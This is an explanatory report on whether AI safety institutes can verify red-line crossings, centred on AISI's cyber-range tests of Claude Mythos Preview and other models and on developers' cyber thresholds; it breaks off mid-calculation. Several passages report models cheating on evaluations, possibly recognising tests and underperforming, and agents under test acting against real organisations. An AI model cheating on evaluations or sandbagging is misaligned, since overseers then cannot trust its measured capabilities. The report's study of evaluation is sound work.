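# Can AI safety institutes verify that a developer has crossed a red line?

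## What a red line is and what checking it requires

An AI red line is a limit on an AI system's abilities, its actions or its uses, together with a response to crossing that limit. Typical examples concern help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, and systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In 2024 scientists, governments and AI companies wrote such limits into joint documents, and several governments set up institutes to test the most advanced models. Those institutes seem the natural bodies to check whether a developer has crossed a line, but whether they can do so depends a good deal on the kind of line, since checking a ban on a use requires quite different evidence from checking a ban on an ability.

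Some uses of "red line" are stricter than others. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, defines red lines as non-negotiable prohibitions. Developers more often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to act. The promised action may be an extra safeguard rather than a halt, so a model can pass a threshold without its developer breaching a commitment. To prove a breach, a tester must show both that the model has the ability and that the promised safeguards are missing or too weak.

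### Four kinds of limit

A red line on use restricts what people do with an AI system. Under a ban on mass surveillance in public places, the system may well be able to track passers-by, but the offence is deploying it for that purpose. Proving this takes ordinary legal evidence, such as contracts, camera logs and witnesses, which testing the model cannot provide. Enforcement typically comes afterwards, through penalties, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). Even then, the facts can be hard to establish. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, gathered 76 experts in London in December 2025, and some of them raised the case of weapons that need a human's approval to fire. Its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), says it is hard to tell an officer who weighs each recommendation from one who rubber-stamps it.

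A limit on behaviour applies to the AI system itself, whatever its user asks for. For example, the World Economic Forum's list includes a rule that AI systems must not break into computer systems without authorisation. One authenticated log of such a break-in is enough to show that a system has crossed this line. Showing compliance is harder, because the rule covers every possible input, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that users write to get round a model's safeguards.

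A capability limit concerns what a system could do if someone tried to get it to. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the wording, which predates Anthropic's rewrite of its framework in February 2026. The best evidence would come from an uplift study, in which some participants work with the model and others with ordinary resources, and the tester compares how far each group gets. Capability limits suit an institute because it can check them before release, without anyone having built a weapon.

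A red line can be a limit on estimated risk. For example, Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a rule that a system must not add more than Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do X dollars' worth of damage. No single observation can show that a developer has crossed such a limit, because the limit is on a probability, which has to be estimated by combining test scores with assumptions about attackers, victims and defences. Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advise companies to use risk limits to set capability thresholds, then decide mainly by those thresholds. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has some features of a risk limit. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the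 law quantifies the harm (more than 50 deaths, or over a billion dollars in damage) but not its likelihood, covering risks that could "plausibly contribute" to that harm.

The same danger can fall under all four kinds of red line, and a model can cross one kind without crossing another. For example, a model may know enough to guide a novice towards a pathogen but have safeguards that block every such request. That model has crossed a capability limit but not a behavioural one. An institute that tests only the public version will see the refusals and may learn nothing about the underlying ability.

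### From Beijing to the Global Call

The second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced an early joint list of red lines. The organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists three Turing Award winners among the participants, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. Two limit capabilities, so that no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval, or to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. Another limits behaviour by barring actions that unduly increase a system's own power. A fourth concerns substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. The fifth protects the checking of the other four by ruling out systems that can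 consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross a line. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers and wanted measurement methods ready before there was any serious risk of a crossing.

Companies and governments took up the idea in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, assess whether their models had breached them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The text leaves the form of a threshold open and ends with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should do this. Companies should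 consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate". The next day, 27 nations and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists two abilities they had in mind: meaningfully helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

That September the IDAIS scientists met again, in Venice, and called for research into techniques that would let states rigorously verify developers' safety claims, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The request shows that, six months after writing the red lines, the scientists still thought the means of checking them had yet to be invented.

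The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, which is less than three months away as of early October 2026. The campaign left the choice of lines to governments but specified the structure of an agreement. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* quotes three pillars: a list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee both.

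### The chain from a sentence to a response

A red line's wording does not specify what to measure. Getting from that wording to any action takes several steps, and a finding is only as reliable as the weakest step. The table uses the Beijing line on cyberattacks as an example, and every detail below the first row is invented.

| Link | The cyberattack line, worked through |
|---|---|
| Written line | No AI system may be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss |
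| Risk model | Criminals with little skill point a model at mid-sized firms and extort money |
| Capability threshold | The model can take over a mid-sized firm's network without human help |
| Indicator | Share of attempts that end in full control of a simulated network |
| Test | Twenty attempts, with standard attack tools and a set computing budget |
| Judgement | A panel finds that five successes meet the threshold |
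| Response | The developer withholds the model until it has added safeguards |

If a red line uses a word like "serious" without putting a figure on it, a developer and an institute may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the line was crossed. The OECD.AI essay recommends drawing two boundaries, one around clearly acceptable conduct and one around clearly unacceptable conduct, and narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This works better for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for "unduly" seeking power, which could describe any system that asks for more computing time to finish its job. Advice on weapons is also difficult because, as the World Economic Forum's list notes, what counts as effective advice depends on who receives it.

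The next requirement is a risk model, an explicit account of how a capability leads to harm. If most real losses come from skilled gangs that a model merely makes faster, a test of whether the model can attack unaided measures the wrong thing, however accurate the test is. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, and that the harm also depends on who attacks and how well the target defends itself. Making a red line more exact does not solve this problem and may worsen it. One researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said of red lines on self-improving AI, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. This seems to be a real drawback, since a tester can only test the concrete version.

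*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a usable standard for the threshold itself: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same finding about the same model. Many published thresholds would fail it. Jackson and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift", which identifies the right concern but gives an enforcer no number. A threshold with a number also needs an indicator, a measurement that shows whether the number has been reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits Anthropic with a fairly precise figure for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, but marks the company down because it did not say how it would measure that acceleration. The cyberattack example would have the same fault if the tester counted solved hacking puzzles, because that count has no stated relation to taking over a firm's network.

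The test can miss a capability if testers put too little effort into drawing it out. A model given few tools and a small computing budget may score zero out of twenty even if it could do some of the tasks with more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it also reports the elicitation, meaning the effort spent on getting the model to perform at its best.

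Someone must then decide whether five successes out of twenty count as a crossing. If the panel sets the threshold after seeing the score, it can choose six and avoid finding a crossing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats detecting a breach and penalising or stopping the offender as separate tasks, so a developer may still release the model after an institute has verified a crossing.

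### Missed crossings and false alarms

A check can miss a crossing or raise a false alarm about a model that is within the limit. A missed crossing lets a dangerous model pass, which may lead to deaths. False alarms delay useful products, and after a few of them governments start to ignore them. They can happen because the test questions were in the model's training data, or because a simulated network used in a hacking test was easier to attack than any real one. For chemical and biological tests, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether the results under- or overestimate the risk.

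The two errors are not equally easy to avoid, because it is easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model takes over the simulated network once, and the tester can rule out a leak of the answers, the model has the ability. If it fails, it might still succeed on another attempt. For thresholds about helping people, one success is not enough, since the tester must show a difference between groups.

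A tester can miss a harmful ability that a criminal finds by trying more often. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in a thousand independent tries. A tester who makes a hundred tries has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), while a criminal who makes a thousand has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. In general, a tester who sees no success in *n* tries can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. The difference in the number of tries matters most where each try takes little time, as in hacking, and less where each takes months in a laboratory.

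Even that bound holds only for the tester's own prompts, tools and budget. *Frontier Lag* reports an observation by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that models which fail a bare test often succeed with better tools. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, a worry that came up at the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) writes what is left over as a set, the relevant capabilities minus the assessed ones:

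$$\mathcal{K}_{\text{uncharacterized}} = \mathcal{K}_{\text{relevant}} \setminus \mathcal{K}_{\text{assessed}}$$

The paper also cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous ability has gone undetected. Still, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

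This asymmetry explains why the Beijing signatories placed the burden of proof on developers. If nobody can prove that an ability is absent, most outcomes depend on the rule for unclear cases. Requiring developers to prove safety will hold back some harmless models, but some dangerous ones will get through if regulators must prove a crossing. The OECD.AI essay openly accepts that harmless models may be held back, and concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot show that their systems will stay within a behavioural line. It compares them to the operator of a nuclear plant, who gets no licence until the safety case is good enough. The obvious objection is that a standard no current model can meet amounts to a ban on current models. Some of the interviewed AI researchers had a milder worry, that lines set too early would handicap beneficial work.

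### Who does the testing

How much weight a test result carries can depend on who ran the test. A developer has the fullest access to its own model, including unreleased versions and training records, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. A contractor is an outsider, but the developer chooses it, pays it and decides what it can see. A government institute with a voluntary agreement does not depend on the developer's fees, but it needs the developer's goodwill to get access. Only a body with legal powers can require access and punish a refusal.

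Independent verification needs a body that the developer does not control and evidence that this body gathered or checked itself. A regulator that reads only the developer's reports meets only the first condition, whatever its legal powers. Some participants at The Future Society's London meeting favoured a middle option between contractor and regulator, in which the state sets the acceptable level of risk and licenses private verifiers to check models against it.

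This report refers often to three public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and also relies on such agreements. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and has legal powers over them.

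A voluntary institute usually controls only one step, the test. The developer writes the threshold in its own framework and decides on the response. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the UK AI Safety Institute reported that it had evaluated 16 models and insisted that the results were a basis on which governments could decide whether to step in, not "government safety certificates". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found similar limits in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its own results, and outside the EU no jurisdiction placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The jurisdictions' prohibitions also cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities,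 so enforcement mostly has to wait until harm occurs.

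## A government test of attack capability: Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Cyberattack is the easiest of the dangers that red lines cover to test directly, because a tester can build a network for a model to attack without harming anyone. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested it that month. It was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. AISI designed the test, ran it and published the scores, so it is a good case for examining what an institute can establish when it controls the measurement.

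### From hacking puzzles to a whole network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a two-part evaluation. The first part used capture-the-flag tasks, in which AISI hides a string of characters (the flag) in a vulnerable system and the model must retrieve it. Each task isolates one skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). The tasks fall into four tiers of difficulty, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines by the experience a person would need. Tasks in the lowest tier suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, while those in the highest usually require ten or more years in the field.

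Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert tier. Before April 2025 no model could complete any task at that level. Each score is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Some accounts, including Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, give Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent instead. The Digital Watch article covers AISI's next evaluation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent. AISI may have changed some tasks or repeated the runs between the two evaluations. The difference of about four points between Mythos Preview's scores is unimportant, and The Decoder puts the gap between the two models within the margin of error.

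A model that solves such puzzles may still be unable to carry out an attack, since an intruder has to complete dozens of steps across many machines without losing track. AISI built "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can do this. It is a cyber range, a simulated network with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. According to The Decoder, it must find weaknesses, steal credentials and use them to move from machine to machine.

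AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. A run's score is the number of steps completed, and only a run that reaches step 32 counts as a full takeover. In its cyber tests, AISI normally allows internet access and switches off the developer's classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests, so the tests measure capability. AISI explained this practice after an incident in August 2026 in which agents under test acted against real organisations.

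The score also has to reflect an actual attack, because a model can sometimes cheat by finding the answer elsewhere. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, so staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

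### Reconciling the published scores

In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, came second, averaging 16 steps and never completing the attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. Articles cite both results for "Mythos", and both are correct because they refer to different versions.

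The results for GPT-5.5 are less clear. Digital Watch reports that the model completed 2 of 10 runs in AISI's evaluation at the end of April, while AISI gave 3 of 10 in May without commenting on the difference. The later figure may belong to a variant, since The Decoder calls the model in AISI's May chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, or AISI may have run the test again.

The newest scores come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, published on 23 July and updated on 12 August (CAISI, 2026). It tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 runs. By then, four publicly released closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) had also completed it. The two most capable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but CAISI does not name them.

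| Published | Model | Complete runs | Average steps (of 32) | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–31% |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7–65% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | not given | 3–56% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | not given | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not given | 26–88% |
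| July–August 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | under 1–45% |
| July–August 2026 | Most capable US models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | 26–88% and 35–93% |

The average number of steps uses more of the data than the count of complete runs, but steps differ in difficulty, so a model that averages 16 is not necessarily halfway to a takeover. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but lose track of a long operation. AISI notes that step counts alone cannot distinguish the two. The distinction matters for a red line because a human accomplice could perhaps provide a plan more easily than hacking skill.

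### What ten runs can establish

The intervals in the last column follow from the binomial distribution, on the assumption that the runs are independent and share one underlying success rate. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

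The solutions are about 0.07 and 0.65, so AISI's April result is compatible with a model that takes over this network once in fifteen tries or one that does so twice in three. A criminal who made three independent attempts would have about a 19 per cent chance of at least one takeover at the lower limit and a 96 per cent chance at the upper.

Whether such a wide interval matters depends on how the red line is worded. If the line says that no model may be *able* to take over a network of this kind, the three complete runs show that the model has crossed it, however wide the interval. If the line is a success rate of 25 per cent, as in the invented example of five successes in twenty attempts, 3 out of 10 doesn't establish whether the model's true rate is above it. The newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10 is just enough to do so, since the lower limit of its interval is 26 per cent.

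Ten runs each are also too few to compare two versions of a model. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The doubling from April to May may be real, but these twenty runs do not establish it. AISI would need between forty and fifty runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent. AISI does have other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, chiefly that it completed a second range which the earlier one had failed.

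Showing that a model lacks the ability takes far more runs. Opus 4.6 had no complete run in ten, and the highest success rate compatible with that result, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

(The table gives 31 per cent because its intervals are two-sided.) So a model that would take over the network in a quarter of its attempts could plausibly score zero. To rule out a success rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 300 straight failures by the 3/*n* rule, or exactly 299 (the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05).

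An institute could afford 299 runs. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so 299 runs would cost about $25,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take 2,995 runs and about $255,000, though newer models may cost more per token. AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which adds runs where an estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

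A more serious problem is that all these runs would use one network. The interval describes only how the model would do if AISI repeated the same exercise. To calculate a margin of error for other networks, a tester needs many different ranges, and AISI had two in May.

### How the token budget changes the score

The statistics above all assume a fixed token budget, and AISI's own research suggests that the budget can matter as much as the number of runs. Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep budgets small, because most models stopped making progress early. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. To let them do so, AISI added a compaction tool, which helps a model keep track of a long history within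 its limited working memory. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a little over five percentage points per doubling. If the threshold were 20 per cent, whether this model crossed it would depend on how many tokens the tester allowed. An average run at 50 million tokens cost around $10, which a criminal group could easily afford.

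AISI repeated the warning in July 2026 with a wider set of benchmarks. Its *More compute, more capability* argues that evaluators should publish the whole curve of success against tokens spent, rather than a score at a single budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. This applies to the April result because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. Three out of ten is therefore an estimate of what it could do with 100 million tokens, and an attacker who could pay for more might do better.

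The token budget has a particularly large effect on results for The Last Ones. No model completed the range on fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped its runs at 10 million, as it did for some older models, Mythos Preview would have scored zero out of ten. AISI could then have correctly calculated that the success rate was below 26 per cent, but only for an attacker who stops at 10 million tokens. At 100 million tokens, the observed rate was 30 per cent. More runs at the lower cap would have made the estimate more precise, but no closer to the success rate at the larger budget, which is the one that matters.

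Plotting a model's progress against its token budget can show whether it failed for lack of ability or lack of tokens. According to The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o level off early on The Last Ones, and a flat curve is much better evidence of inability than a score of zero alone. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's performance has stopped improving with more tokens. This may be expensive for long tasks. Across AISI's cyber tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, the tokens needed rose nearly in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work.

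Extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suspects that the gains are largest on tasks where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. AISI also could not precisely separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

### How quickly a negative result goes out of date

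AISI also estimates how fast attack capability is growing, which determines how long a finding that a developer has not yet crossed a red line stays useful. It uses the time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI measured human completion times for over a third of the tasks in the capture-the-flag suite and asked experts to estimate the rest. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

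In November 2025 this gave a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. AISI reports that leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizon would grow less than threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

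The suite is poorly suited to measuring models this strong. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token budget, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Without this cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The cap keeps models comparable over time, but it limits the performance of the strongest ones.

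When AISI raised the token budget to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, takes 12 hours, so the higher figure seems to be an extrapolation. The trend also became about 60 per cent steeper for models released over the past year. The Decoder gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. Both ranges are shorter than 4.7 months because they cover only recent models. It would be unwise to plan around any one of these numbers, but a regulator who tests a company's models once a year will miss more than one doubling even at the slowest estimate, and several at the others.

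### The missing defenders

The range itself makes the model look stronger than it is, unlike most of the possible errors described so far. The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty when the model does something that would set off an alarm. As CAISI points out, its builders also deliberately included an attack path, whereas a real intruder cannot be sure that one exists. For these reasons, AISI concluded in April only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once someone has given it access to the network. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

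Other work suggests that defences make a considerable difference. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced an open set of ranges in which some machines have defences. Leading models altered their attack code to get past these defences, but they also left signs that a defender could notice, and their results varied a lot from run to run. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's newest model succeeded in all of Irregular's network attack simulations. The same model scored 52 per cent on tests of evading detection, compared with 51 for its predecessor, and it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. A perfect score on simulated networks is therefore limited evidence of how a model would perform against real ones.

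In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the research organisation RAND draws the same lesson from its own experiments and calls for tests with active defenders. In April AISI announced plans for ranges with monitoring, intrusion-detection software on individual machines, and real-time responses to attacks. The Last Ones still had none of these defences in the August assessment. AISI's list of posts includes no newer range result, so its published evidence from ranges still concerns undefended networks.

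### Which lines the test can settle

Suppose a red line said that no AI system may be able to take over a small, undefended company network after gaining access to it. Mythos Preview would have crossed that line in April 2026, and Kimi K3 would have crossed it by August. AISI doesn't need to take either developer's word for this, because it built the network and ran the attacks itself. It did rely on Anthropic to provide Mythos Preview.

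The red lines that governments and scientists have discussed require more than success on a simulated network. The Beijing line concerns attacks that cause serious financial loss, which a simulated attack does not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), by Anterola, Ball and colleagues, treats results on The Last Ones as the best public proxy for the ability to carry out a multi-step attack, but not as a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating results on the range as a forecast of damage, although a few months without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the capability is harmless.

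The range also cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold that mentions hardened targets, as OpenAI's thresholds do. OpenAI ruled out its highest level for GPT-5.6 Sol by having the model look for exploitable flaws in widely used, hardened software. AISI could not have reached that conclusion from The Last Ones, however many runs it made. The range cannot show whether a model obeys a rule against unauthorised break-ins either, because the testers have told the model to break in.

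The same test could also provide evidence that a model stays within a cyber limit. The range's lack of defences is an advantage here, because a model that cannot get through an easy network is unlikely to get through a hard one. A few hundred failures, on a curve that has clearly gone flat, would be respectable evidence. In 2024 AISI published a template for this kind of argument, which forms the part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) claiming that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

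This argument has gaps. The range has an intended route, and a model that fails on that route might find an easier one in a real company. A skilled criminal could also help the model past the step where it gets stuck. The model might even recognise the test and deliberately underperform. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment, and the agent identified the institute by name despite AISI's precautions. This makes a failure on The Last Ones weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, though it does not show that any model has failed the test deliberately.

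AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, shows that a failed test can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Mythos Preview could not complete the range in April. AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers and never reached the rest. In May the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so an April certification that Mythos Preview could not do this would have been wrong about a model of the same name within weeks.

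## From test scores to risk: models of AI-assisted cyberattack

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a model that could take over AISI's simulated company network, but only OpenAI had a rule that applied. It classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, a level at which its framework calls for extra safeguards, and released the model with those safeguards and a Trusted Access programme. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which had done at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's definition of High.

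Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but no cyber threshold of its own required them. An institute with both sets of scores could have confirmed that GPT-5.5 had crossed a line, but it could have reported only a capability for Mythos Preview, not a breach. To treat the two models alike, the institute would need a line that applies to both companies and a reason, which risk models are meant to supply, for drawing it at one score rather than another.

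### How developers' cyber thresholds differ

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the wording of cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. It predates the workshop paper on risk modelling and shares some of its authors. The table paraphrases several of the thresholds. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix.

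| Developer and level | What crosses the line | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | How hard "reasonably hardened" is |
| OpenAI, Critical | Developing working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a broad goal | How many systems are "many" |
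| Google DeepMind, Level 1 | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm is severe |
| Meta, first of three outcomes | Taking over a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, cheaply or quickly | The price and the time limit |
| Microsoft, High | Meaningfully helping a low- to medium-skilled attacker cause highly disruptive attacks | How much help is meaningful |
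| Magic | Cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | The cost before AI |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No cyber threshold | Everything |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much harm would follow. The same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's, for instance if few criminals could get access to it. Meta also starts from outcomes, but ties each one to an attack scenario and the abilities that scenario requires.

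The Berkeley paper also criticises many frameworks for comparing a new model with earlier AI models instead of with a world without AI. If five successive models each raised the risk by 20 per cent, and developers dismissed each increase as small, the risk would reach about 2.5 times its starting level (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49). OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a numerical threshold, which a model would cross if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed the threshold, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

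### When a company moves or applies its own line

Anthropic never finished defining its cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, described worrying abilities such as discovering chains of zero-day exploits, but said the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". The Berkeley paper lists this passage among the thresholds, whereas Anterola and colleagues treat it as a deferral. The second reading seems better, since the passage specified no definite safeguards for a model that crossed the threshold. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but it has no commitment to act if a model reaches a given score.

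The rewrite went beyond cyber. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.2, from April, kept two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but no longer names in advance the tests that would show they had been crossed. It calls instead for "a compelling argument" about the risk, which gives an outside tester much less to check. The new policy describes safety as "a collective action problem" because the total risk depends on several developers. That description is fair, and it is also a good reason to set a minimum standard that no single company can lower.

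In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, its highest cyber level, and two days later it began a limited release. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore restricted access to the model rather than withholding it. The wording of the Critical level also makes the decision hard to check. Astra failed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, which is evidence that it did not reach Critical by the second route. That failure does not settle whether it reached Critical by the first route, which concerns zero-day exploits. OpenAI's caution is welcome, but an institute could hardly have proved OpenAI wrong if the company had chosen High.

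### From a tolerated loss to a capability threshold

A risk model can replace such wording with a calculation. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $20 million of damage. The expected harm, in millions of dollars a year, is

$$50\times 2\times 0.05\times 20=100$$

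Now suppose AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate. The expected harm rises to

$$50\times 4\times 0.10\times 20=400$$

Each factor has doubled, so the harm has quadrupled. A test that tracked only the success rate would miss one of the two doublings.

Suppose next that society, through its government, decides to tolerate no more than $250 million a year. If attempts have already doubled, the highest success rate that keeps harm within this limit is

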